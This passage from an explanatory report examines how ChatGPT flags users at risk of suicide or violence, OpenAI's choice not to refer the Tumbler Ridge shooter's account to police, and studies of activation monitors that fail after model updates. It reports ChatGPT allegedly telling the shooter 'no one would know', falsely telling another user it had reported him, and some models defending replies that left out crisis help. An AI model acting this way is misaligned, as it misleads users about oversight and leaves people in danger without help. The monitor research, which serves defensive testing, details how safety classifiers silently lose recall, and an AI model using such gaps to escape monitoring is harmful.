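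If these figures are correct, the trend was a clearer warning than most of the individual messages. Many users might send two worrying messages in a week, but a roughly tenfold increase over four months is much rarer. A system that scored only one message or image at a time would have missed this trend, and could also have missed the meaning of a photograph. The last image Adam sent showed his preparations for suicide, but it scored 0% for self-harm, according to the complaint.

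The family's complaint presents the scores as warnings that OpenAI recorded at the time and failed to act on. But OpenAI also offers its moderation classifier to outside developers, so someone could have produced the scores after his death, much as Adler later ran other classifiers on Brooks's conversation. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* notes that the amended complaint replaced a charge of "reckless indifference" with one of "intentional misconduct".

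In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. The company said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it.

Both sides' figures could be right, because ChatGPT may have urged him to get help 100 times without anyone learning that he was in danger. The repetition is also a warning sign, since a user who needs the same advice for the hundredth time has probably not followed it. Lawsuits from families, including those in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, are still before a San Francisco court, and their outcome may determine what a company owes a user its own system has flagged.

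### The quality of the reply

ChatGPT can respond to signs of distress most quickly by giving a better reply. OpenAI trains it to calm the conversation, refuse to give instructions for self-harm and encourage the user to contact someone. ChatGPT can also move a sensitive conversation that starts with a less suitable model to a safer one, and it can display a local crisis line, such as 988 in the United States. Some laws now require chatbot companies to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users.

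A hotline number helps only if the person uses it. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding in a ChatGPT "therapist" she called Harry. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. ChatGPT had recommended 988, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs to be connected to someone trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

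*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measures how completely models respond to users in distress. Researchers at the AI data company Scale AI had clinicians and crisis counsellors write the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a language model drafted a list of criteria from the clinicians' notes, which the clinicians then revised and extended. Three AI judges decide by majority whether a reply meets each criterion. Every criterion has a weight, and the reply's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. If recognising the danger counts for 20, naming a crisis line for 15 and asking whether the user is alone for 10, a reply that does only the first two scores 35/45, or 78%.

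The best of 25 models scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. The clinicians' own reference replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the criteria while revising those replies. Their score therefore shows that the criteria can be met, but it doesn't measure how well a counsellor would do without seeing the criteria.

Models were better at avoiding harmful content than at giving active help. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content, 70.3% of those for pointing to useful resources, and 46.0% of those for calming the situation. Scores were no better when the user was about to act than when the user was only thinking about it.

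Even when a model recognised the crisis, it often left out part of the recommended help. In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognition, it missed at least one criterion for resources. The rate was 15.9% for the best model and 69.6% for the worst. Because one missing criterion is enough to count, these rates include conversations in which the model still directed the user to help. Rein and colleagues read 200 of the conversations that missed a resource criterion and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The 5.5% that offered no route to human help correspond to about 2% of all the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis.

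In 18% of the 200 conversations, the final reply did not tell the user how to reach human help, sometimes because the model had done so earlier and did not repeat it. The scoring counts only the final reply. This seems reasonable because someone in crisis may not scroll back to find a phone number.

Rein and colleagues also asked the models to choose between their own reply and one that met a criterion they had missed. The models could usually identify the reply that met the criterion when they were given it, but otherwise they usually preferred their own. When their reply had left out resources, they often argued that the omission was right. A model might argue, for instance, that a hotline number is too heavy-handed for somebody who has only hinted at despair. Some clinicians might agree, so more training would help only after experts had settled what the reply should contain.

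A safety filter can make matters worse by leaving a distressed user without a reply. One model returned an empty reply in 34.2% of conversations in which the user's distress escalated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that counted refusals as safe would have counted these empty replies as safe too.

The scores are an imperfect measure of care. Longer replies tended to score higher, and when Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, one leading model fell from first to seventh. They found only weak evidence that a high score matches a clinician's overall opinion of a reply. They also tested the models outside their consumer products, so the results do not cover features like ChatGPT's hotline display. But GeekWire reports a similar pattern in mPACT, a separate set of tests from the startup Mpathic, in which leading models often recognised distress but did not respond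 as a clinician would want.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can receive an alert if the teenager shows signs of acute distress. In August 2026 the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings, prompts and classifiers for users aged 13 to 17, and announced additional alerts about eating disorders.

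The charity Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT a set of test messages in July and early August, then tested these protections by repeating the messages after the launch with the same kinds of accounts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports the results, based on more than 4,000 prompts, and rates the product an "unacceptable risk". The institute is part of Common Sense Media and receives some of its funding from AI companies whose products it tests.

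*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that ChatGPT generally refused to give instructions for suicide or self-harm, but failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers considered necessary. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, in some cases for up to an hour, without triggering an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts on which testers had discussed sensitive topics for weeks.

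The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is. OpenAI gave Fried another explanation, saying that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Accounts with weeks of history had presumably also been linked for longer, so both explanations fit the results. Testers could distinguish between them by linking a new account, using it only for homework for a week and then sending the alarming messages. If no alert came, slow linking could not be the reason.

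Either explanation would be a problem for parents. If alerts require weeks of history, they may not help a teenager who reveals a plan in the first conversation. If linking takes hours, a mother who sets up the controls after a frightening evening could wrongly believe they are already working. OpenAI could easily reduce the second risk by showing parents when alerts become active.

OpenAI also disputed the finding about crisis referrals, saying its own data showed more hotline displays to users under 18 during the period. That increase doesn't contradict the test. Displays can rise because more teenagers mention suicide or because the classifier raises more false alarms, and a count of displays doesn't measure how many teenagers needed a hotline number but didn't see one.

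The alerts also protect only teenagers whom ChatGPT recognises as teenagers. The testers registered some accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT they were 13. None of these accounts switched to the teen version in many days of testing. OpenAI says its age prediction deliberately uses several signals, can take up to two weeks and gives users some extra protection in the meantime.

### Trusted Contact

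For adults, OpenAI began to offer an optional alert called Trusted Contact on May 7, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings, such as a friend or relative. That person receives an invitation and has a week to accept it.
2. If an automated system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person and suggests ways to start the conversation.
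3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case. OpenAI aims to complete these reviews in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app.

The message tells the contact that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way and asks them to check in with the user. It contains no quotations or transcript. The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can also withdraw.

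OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that a conversation goes to a reviewer under this scheme only after ChatGPT has warned the user. The page mentions only suicide, whereas the May announcement referred to self-harm more generally, so it is unclear whether self-injury without suicidal intent would lead to an alert. The page also says that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service. A reviewer may take an hour to assess the conversation, and the contact may be asleep when the alert arrives.

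Because people have to sign up, the service needs far fewer reviewers than in the earlier calculation. If 10 million people enrolled (an invented number) and the classifier had the same error rates as in the low-threshold example, it would produce about 113,000 flags a week, and reviewing them would take some 240 full-time staff. OpenAI describes its team as small, so it probably has fewer enrolled users or a stricter threshold. A strict threshold would suit an alert to another person, but many enrolled users in danger would never trigger an alert.

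The opt-in design also limits whom Trusted Contact can reach. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that neither the reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, nor her editor had ever seen a notice about the feature, though both use ChatGPT. A colleague who opened a new account didn't see one either. When the colleague asked about the feature in a voice conversation, ChatGPT didn't recognise it and suggested that she might be thinking of another app. After being corrected, it confirmed that the feature existed. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the feature doesn't yet work in voice conversations, and that in typed ones ChatGPT "may" suggest it to a user in distress. She said that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

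Wilcox told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before they are in an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset. She had held focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. They wanted to be able to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

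These people already had peer support and knew how much it could help. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. Those who have never told anyone may be the least willing to name a contact. Trusted Contact might therefore not have helped Rottenberg, who hid her suicidal thoughts from everyone close to her.

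### Privacy, false alarms and silence

Alerting another person means sharing something the user may have told nobody else. Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert quoted by eWeek, doubted that AI could recognise distress with enough nuance, but warned that human moderation would raise privacy concerns. Trusted Contact reduces these concerns because users consent in advance and are warned before a review, but a stranger still reads the conversation. The feature covers only danger to the user. OpenAI handles threats to other people separately and can refer them to the police.

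Leaving out the transcript protects the user's privacy but makes the alert harder to interpret. A sister who receives one can't tell whether her brother described a plan or was writing a dark short story that was wrongly flagged despite two layers of checking. She has to ask him, as OpenAI intends. If he was writing a story, the alert probably leads only to an awkward phone call. An alert about a teenager could do much more harm, for example if it goes to the parent whose behaviour is causing the distress.

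Warning the user before the review involves a similar compromise. It treats him fairly and may prompt him to call his contact himself, but it also lets a user who doesn't want help insist that he was joking, close the app or switch to a chatbot that alerts nobody.

The effect of alerts on users' honesty may be the hardest to measure. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that chatbots appeal to people partly because they are free, always available and don't judge. Some users may stop mentioning suicide once they know that ChatGPT might tell someone. The share of conversations with signs of suicidal planning would then fall in OpenAI's figures, even if those users were no safer.

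OpenAI could look for this effect by telling a random half of new users about Trusted Contact when they sign up and the other half later. If the informed users mentioned suicide less often, an anonymous survey could help show whether they were feeling better or hiding more of their suicidal thoughts. The company could also ask contacts whether an alert was justified and whether they had managed to reach the person. It could then estimate the alerts' precision (the share that were justified) using information about what happened outside the chat, which a reviewer with only the transcript wouldn't have.

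## The Tumbler Ridge account: a flag that was not passed to police

Trusted Contact covers users who may harm themselves. When a user may harm somebody else, OpenAI decides whether to tell the police. In June 2025 its software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and banned it but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town of 2,700, and then herself. Because OpenAI had already found the account, the dispute is mainly about what it should have done next.

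### From detection to ban

Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers assessed the account after the automated system detected it. OpenAI concluded that the user had broken its rules and closed the account, but did not refer her to the police because it did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for a referral required.

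The letter does not describe her messages. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), the account was found by systems that scan for misuse, including use that may further violent activities. In CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, OpenAI confirmed that staff had considered referring the account to police. The company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, only after the shooting.

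Victims and their families, who are suing OpenAI, describe the decision differently. They allege that an internal safety team recommended sending the chat logs to police and that company leaders vetoed this, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). They also claim that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision. Jason Kwon, another OpenAI executive, defended Lehane. No court has tested either account.

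What OpenAI needs to fix depends on which version is true. If reviewers correctly applied a strict rule, OpenAI needed a better rule. If they recommended a referral and executives overruled them, a new rule would have changed little, because trained reviewers had already recognised the danger. OpenAI would then need to let the safety team contact the police itself, or at least make executives record their reasons for refusing.

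### The ban and the second account

A ban stops someone from using an account to prepare violence, but the company can also no longer see what that person does. If they open a new account and the company doesn't recognise them, a reviewer who sees a worrying message there won't know that a colleague has already banned its author for the same thing.

OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it missed Van Rootselaar's second account. The company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. O'Leary promised to strengthen the system and prioritize the most dangerous offenders.

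She apparently used the second account for months after the first was closed in June 2025. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post based partly on TechCrunch's reporting, summarises what OpenAI told the court about her behaviour after ChatGPT updates that autumn. According to OpenAI, she received a series of safer replies, wrote that she disliked the newer versions and said she would use another company's model. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. The plaintiffs claim that the same updates made it easier for her to get violent content.

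If OpenAI is right, the updates made ChatGPT safer but may also have sent a dangerous user to a service that had no record of her. Bans can have the same effect, whereas a police report concerns the person, whichever chatbot they use next.

OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused over 1,800 of her requests and had suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help. These figures support its claim that the chatbot often resisted, but so many refusals are also a warning sign, like the repeated advice to seek help in Adam Raine's case. Refusals are easy to count for each account. If many of these came from the second account, a count could have flagged it for review even though OpenAI had not connected it with the first.

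### The referral threshold before and after

OpenAI's standard for telling the police has kept almost the same wording, but reviewers can now apply it to less explicit evidence:

| | June 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Evidence | Credible and imminent planning | The user need not have discussed the target, means and timing |
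| Difficult cases | Staff considered a referral | Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess the risk |
| Outcome for this account | Ban | Ban and referral, according to OpenAI |

Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* describes the earlier standard, and O'Leary's letter and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describe the newer one. The OpenAI post, published in April, states that the company notifies the police when a case meets the standard. An earlier OpenAI post, quoted by CP24 after the shooting, said only that the company "may" do so.

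Suppose a user writes that he owns a rifle, hates his former classmates and often imagines shooting them, but mentions no place or date. A reviewer looking for a plan would probably not refer him to police. Under the newer criteria, a psychologist could point out that his messages have become more frequent and more specific, and the reviewer could refer him without waiting for a date.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had consulted experts on its criteria "several months ago", so the revision seems to have begun before the shooting. She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under the revised protocol if it discovered the account today. She didn't say in the letter whether OpenAI had applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. Engineers rerun a regression set when they change a model, and a company that changes its referral threshold could similarly recheck old cases, starting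 with people it has recently banned for violence.

Such a review might have led OpenAI to contact the RCMP before February 2026. This is uncertain because O'Leary gives no exact dates and some of the changes may have followed the shooting.

The word "imminent" is still a problem because OpenAI banned the account eight months before the attack, and few people would call a danger that far away imminent. If the account would qualify today, reviewers must be using the word loosely. A test based on how likely and how serious the violence is would be clearer, but it would also cover many more people.

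### What the reviewers could have known

On December 8, 2026, a court in California unsealed a complaint by Mark Stacey, whose wife was among the victims. The complaint alleges that in May 2025 Van Rootselaar discussed attacks on two real places, a shopping mall in Edmonton and a building in Calgary, and described the weapons she would use in Calgary (McIntyre, 2026, *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT*).

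If these quotations are accurate, she had mentioned a target and a means before the ban. That would weaken OpenAI's finding of no credible planning, if the reviewers had read these conversations. O'Leary says the decision was based on what OpenAI "could see at that time", but doesn't explain what that included. In court, OpenAI has accused the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively.

*‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) reports another allegation from the court documents, that ChatGPT told her it would not call the police and that "no one would know" what she said. The second claim was false, because OpenAI's software was scanning for violence and detected the account in June. ChatGPT had made the opposite mistake with Allan Brooks, telling him that it had reported his conversation when it could not. A chatbot that has no access to information about how it is monitored shouldn't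 promise users that their conversations will or won't be reported or seen.

Anyone who reads the chats now knows what happened afterwards, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A fair judgement of the reviewers would depend on how many other accounts looked similar in June 2025, a number OpenAI has not published. Failing to refer this account was a serious error if there were five others, but the decision is easier to understand if there were 50,000, almost all belonging to people who never hurt anyone.

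Hindsight may also have influenced OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today, since everyone involved knew about the shooting. A blind test would be more convincing. OpenAI could take several hundred accounts banned for violence, including this one, remove names and dates, and alter recognisable details. Reviewers who had not worked on the case could then decide which accounts to refer to the police under the new criteria. The results would show whether they would refer this account and how many others they would refer.

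It is also unclear what the police would have done with a report from OpenAI. They had dealt with Van Rootselaar several times and had apprehended her more than once under the province's Mental Health Act. The report might have added little to what they knew, or it might have given them evidence they lacked that someone with a known history of mental health crises was talking about killing strangers.

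### Published figures on referrals

OpenAI publishes figures on its dealings with governments, but they mostly concern requests that it receives. The figures for 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, and those for 2025 from a separate report by OpenAI:

| Government requests for user data | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data other than the content of chats | 224 | 620 |
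| Content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of the ten emergency requests it received. All three kinds of request roughly doubled or tripled over the next six months. These requests come from police who already suspect someone, so the figures don't show how often OpenAI contacts police first.

According to the same page, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material. The page gives no corresponding number for threats of violence, although O'Leary promised in the letter to work with Canada on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement".

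To judge the threshold, outsiders would need to know how many accounts OpenAI flagged for violence, how many it banned and how many it referred to police, preferably by country, as well as how many referrals police found justified. Without these numbers, they can't tell how many referrals the new criteria have added each year.

### Arguments for and against a lower threshold

The case for a lower threshold is that a missed threat can lead to many deaths, and the victims never agreed to that risk. Someone planning an attack may never give a chatbot a date, so a rule that requires a complete plan will miss some real attackers. At a meeting in February, Canadian ministers asked OpenAI for a direct point of contact between the company and Canadian police, which O'Leary agreed to set up. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, called for "strong national safeguards", as Omid (2026)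 reported in *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*.

The first argument against passing flags to police is that any search for rare dangers produces false alarms. Most people who write about violence are asking about the news, inventing stories or expressing anger. A mistaken police visit is far worse than showing someone a hotline number they don't need. It may frighten a family, leave a teenager with a police record or turn a mental health crisis into a confrontation.

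Referrals also take up police time. If OpenAI reported one in 100,000 of its billion weekly users each week (an invented rate), police forces would receive 10,000 reports a week. Officers who find no threat in the first 50 may give the next one less attention, so too many referrals could make a real warning easier to miss.

As with alerts about suicide, users who fear being reported to the police may say less or switch to another service. They include people who are horrified by their violent thoughts and would never act on them. Unlike a Trusted Contact alert, a police report doesn't require the user's consent. O'Leary's letter gives the privacy of the "vast majority" of users as a reason for caution.

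These drawbacks depend on which threshold a company lowers. Making the automated detector more sensitive would send reviewers many more conversations, most of them harmless. Lowering the threshold for a referral after human review is better because it affects a much smaller group, in which a trained person has already read the messages and often banned the user for violence. A company could also have a second reviewer, ideally a clinician, read every account banned for violence before it decides against a referral. The amount of work this would take depends on the number of such bans, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

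A company that bans a user could take other steps besides calling the police. According to the judge hearing the lawsuits, a central issue is how ChatGPT answered someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". A mental health crisis team might suit such a user better than armed officers. A company could also alert a minor's parents, though OpenAI did not have such alerts until three months after the ban. It could also watch more closely for such a user's return than it does for ordinary rule-breakers. None of these measures would replace a police report when someone names a target and has a weapon.

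### The dispute over a duty to warn

In spring 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. But OpenAI denies that the law required it to.

The first families sued OpenAI in April (Brumfiel, 2026, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*). Thirty people who were at the shooting filed further complaints on September 2 (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, which he called "inexcusable and disgraceful" (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province announced its own lawsuit on September 21, alleging that OpenAI negligently failed to notify the authorities. By December 8, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits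 over the shooting.

OpenAI's first defence is that the cases belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that on September 18 the company asked the federal court in California to dismiss them on that basis. It argued that the witnesses and records are in the province and that the cases raise questions about local policing, mental health care and gun laws. The argument became more awkward three days later, when the province itself chose to sue in California.

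OpenAI also argues that it does not have the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist". This duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case about a patient who told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman and later killed her. The California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who learns of such a danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The therapist had alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and then released him.

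The comparison with a therapist is weak in two ways. A therapist knows the patient, has clinical training and can ask further questions, while OpenAI's reviewers read text from a stranger among hundreds of millions of users. The duty also usually concerns an identifiable victim, and the places the user allegedly named in May 2025, before the ban, were in Edmonton and Calgary, not Tumbler Ridge, though McIntyre reports that the chats quoted in the complaint later included requests for help in planning the school shooting. But OpenAI did more than transmit messages. Its staff examined this user and considered whether she was dangerous enough to report, and a therapist's duty depends on the same kind of judgement.

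A duty based only on what a company knows could also encourage companies to monitor less, if flagging a user creates liability and ignoring the user does not. Courts could reduce this incentive by also considering what a reasonably careful company would have discovered.

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI owed the victims such a duty. The answer would affect other cases. In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also denies that it had a duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

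On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all the quoted chats sealed, as The Canadian Press reported in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She allowed narrow redactions, including for details about weapons.

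British Columbia's privacy commissioner has been conducting a separate investigation since June, according to The Canadian Press's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The commissioner's office had asked OpenAI in February for information about its policies, its practices and its products' interactions with Van Rootselaar, and says the company did not comply. In September it ordered OpenAI to produce the information, and OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order.

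The investigation concerns how ChatGPT uses personal information in its replies and whether those replies could influence behaviour, so it may not settle whether OpenAI should have called the police. But records of OpenAI's policies and of the conversations could help show how much of the danger was visible in June 2025.

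## Monitors that stop working when the model is updated

OpenAI's software detected the Tumbler Ridge account, but a model update can cause detection software to fail. The risk is greatest for activation monitors, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state instead of its text. They need little extra compute because the model computes that state anyway, and they can detect things that don't appear in the text. In Kaplan's drift experiment, for example, internal readings changed even where the model's answers looked normal.

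### How an activation monitor works

As a language model processes a message, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The monitor uses them in three steps:

1. It takes the activations from one layer, either for the last token or averaged over the message. A model with 7 billion weights typically gives about 4,000 numbers.
2. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
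3. If the total reaches a threshold, the monitor flags the message.

In symbols, the monitor flags message *x* when

$$s(x) = w_1 h_1(x) + w_2 h_2(x) + \dots + w_d h_d(x) + b \geq T$$

Here the *h* values are the activations, the *w* values are the weights, *b* is a constant and *T* is the threshold. Engineers find the weights by training the classifier on labelled messages, such as requests marked harmful or harmless. They then choose *T* so that the monitor flags only a small share of harmless messages, for example 1%.

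Suppose a monitor scores each message by doubling one activation and subtracting another, and flags scores above 1.5. A message hinting at suicide produces activations of 0.9 and 0.2, so it scores 1.6 and is flagged. After an update, the same message produces 0.8 and 0.3 and scores 1.3, so the monitor misses it. The new model may still answer the message as well as the old one did, because developers train models to produce good outputs, and nothing in that training requires a model to keep the same information in the same activations.

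### Which updates do the damage

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained monitors on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested the unchanged monitors on updated versions of those models. The four monitors were trained to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe requests among similar-sounding safe ones. Five of the 12 updates were kinds of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. The other seven involved fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Duan trained each monitor five times on each of six layers, which gave 2,520 tests after leaving out quantized versions that were not available for Gemma.

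The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful message above a randomly chosen harmless one (or the equivalent for the other monitors). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Duan counted a drop of at least 0.05 as big and considered a monitor with an AUC below 0.70 unusable.

| Update | Median change in AUC | Cells with a big drop | Unusable monitors |
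|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, added weights kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, added weights merged into the model | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all the updates, the monitor for personal information had a big drop in 57.1% of cells, compared with 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for telling unsafe requests from similar safe ones. The personal information monitor was also the weakest before the updates, and some of the fine-tuning had changed how the models handled such information. But the purpose of an update is a poor guide to which monitor will fail. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models when to refuse, yet the monitor for telling unsafe requests from similar safe ones had big drops least often.

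A monitor can catch noticeably fewer cases even when its AUC barely changes. The high-stakes monitor's median AUC fell by 0.014, but its recall at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. In a smaller check of 12 cells, AUC fell by 0.082 for monitors that read the model's reply and by 0.030 for those that read the user's message. A model update may therefore affect a service that uses activations to detect unsafe advice in replies more than one that uses them to detect distress in users' messages.

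Duan could partly predict the losses from information available before testing the updated model, such as the layer and the monitor's original accuracy. For types of update left out of the predictor's training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of averages. For a model left out of the predictor's training, the advantage was much smaller, 0.67 against 0.64. Such predictions can help engineers decide which monitors to test first, but engineers still need to run the tests.

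Retraining a monitor on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the model still held the information in a form that a linear classifier could use. Duan also found a repair that needs neither retraining nor new labels. Engineers run the same unlabelled messages through the old and new models, then calculate a transformation that maps the new activations onto the old ones so that the original monitor can use them. Of the 216 cells tested, 111 needed repair, and this method recovered at least half of the lost AUC in all of them. That is a lenient standard for success, but the typical results were much better. For example, the AUC of the harmful-request monitor returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the updates.

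### Good rankings with the wrong threshold

AUC measures only whether harmful messages score higher than harmless ones. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but many harmless messages may now exceed the threshold.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran 18 tests for this fault across 16 updates between publicly released models. They set each monitor to flag 1% of harmless messages, then kept its threshold fixed. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. No AUC changed by more than 0.0058, and Duan's criteria would have passed all 18 monitors.

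In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after an update that turned a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. That is a bigger change than most live services would make, and nine of the 11 affected tests started from a base model. But Shire and Kim also tested four updates from one released chat model to the next, and the false alarm rate at least doubled after one and fell by at least half after another.

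The downward change is more dangerous. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the monitor's recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, and its false alarms fell by about 95%. Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages, 1,000 of them harmful:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 738 | 365 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 990 | about 54 |
| Precision | 43% | 87% |
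| Harmful messages missed | 262 | 635 |

The number of flags falls by about three-quarters, and a much larger share of them are correct. Reviewers might well welcome this and conclude that the new model attracts less abuse, even though the monitor misses more than twice as many harmful messages as before.

Safety training can raise a monitor's false alarm rate more than training on general instructions does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model for 100 steps on safety examples, and the false alarm rate at the worst-affected layer rose to 10.5 times its target. After the same amount of training on general instructions, the rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.4 times the target.

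Duan's repair doesn't reliably solve the threshold problem. Shire and Kim tried two ways of calculating the transformation. Both preserved the AUC, but the false alarm rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one method and in 13 with the other. A simpler repair worked better for false alarms. They ran 1,000 stored harmless messages through the updated model and chose a new threshold that 1% of those messages reached. In the nine tests where they report this repair, the false alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

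Resetting the threshold may not restore the original recall. After the update that caused the most false alarms, recall at the new threshold was 35.1%, compared with 39.6% for the original model. Engineers need labelled harmful messages to detect such a loss.

### Simulated drift and false confidence

An earlier study, *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), reported a much larger failure. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. They used two Qwen models to produce embeddings of 10,000 public comments, half of them toxic. They then simulated drift by altering the numbers, for example by adding random noise, without updating either model, and tested the unchanged classifiers.

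With noise of about 0.02 per number, the AUC fell from 0.85 to about 0.50, no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell much less, from 85% to 73%, and it was more than 80% confident in 72% of its mistakes. When it was 90% confident, it was right only 56% of the time. A linear classifier calculates its confidence from how far a score lies from the dividing line, so noise can cause a confident mistake by pushing a score far onto the wrong side. A team that watched only average confidence could easily miss the failure.

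We can learn little about real updates from the size of the collapse. Sahoo and colleagues' formula adds noise with a typical size of 0.02 independently to each of the 896 numbers in an embedding. The noise's total length is therefore about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, or 60% of the embedding's length. This turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, although the paper describes a shift of about 1 degree. Another simulation adds the same small vector to every embedding. This should hardly affect the AUC, because all the scores move together, yet the paper reports a similar collapse. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may cause different drift and that nobody knows how large it usually is. The real updates in the other two studies generally caused much smaller losses of AUC.

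The paper also concludes that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, makes toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones. But the base model had 0.6 billion weights and the instruction-tuned model had 4 billion, so the difference in size could explain the result instead.

### Testing monitors at each release

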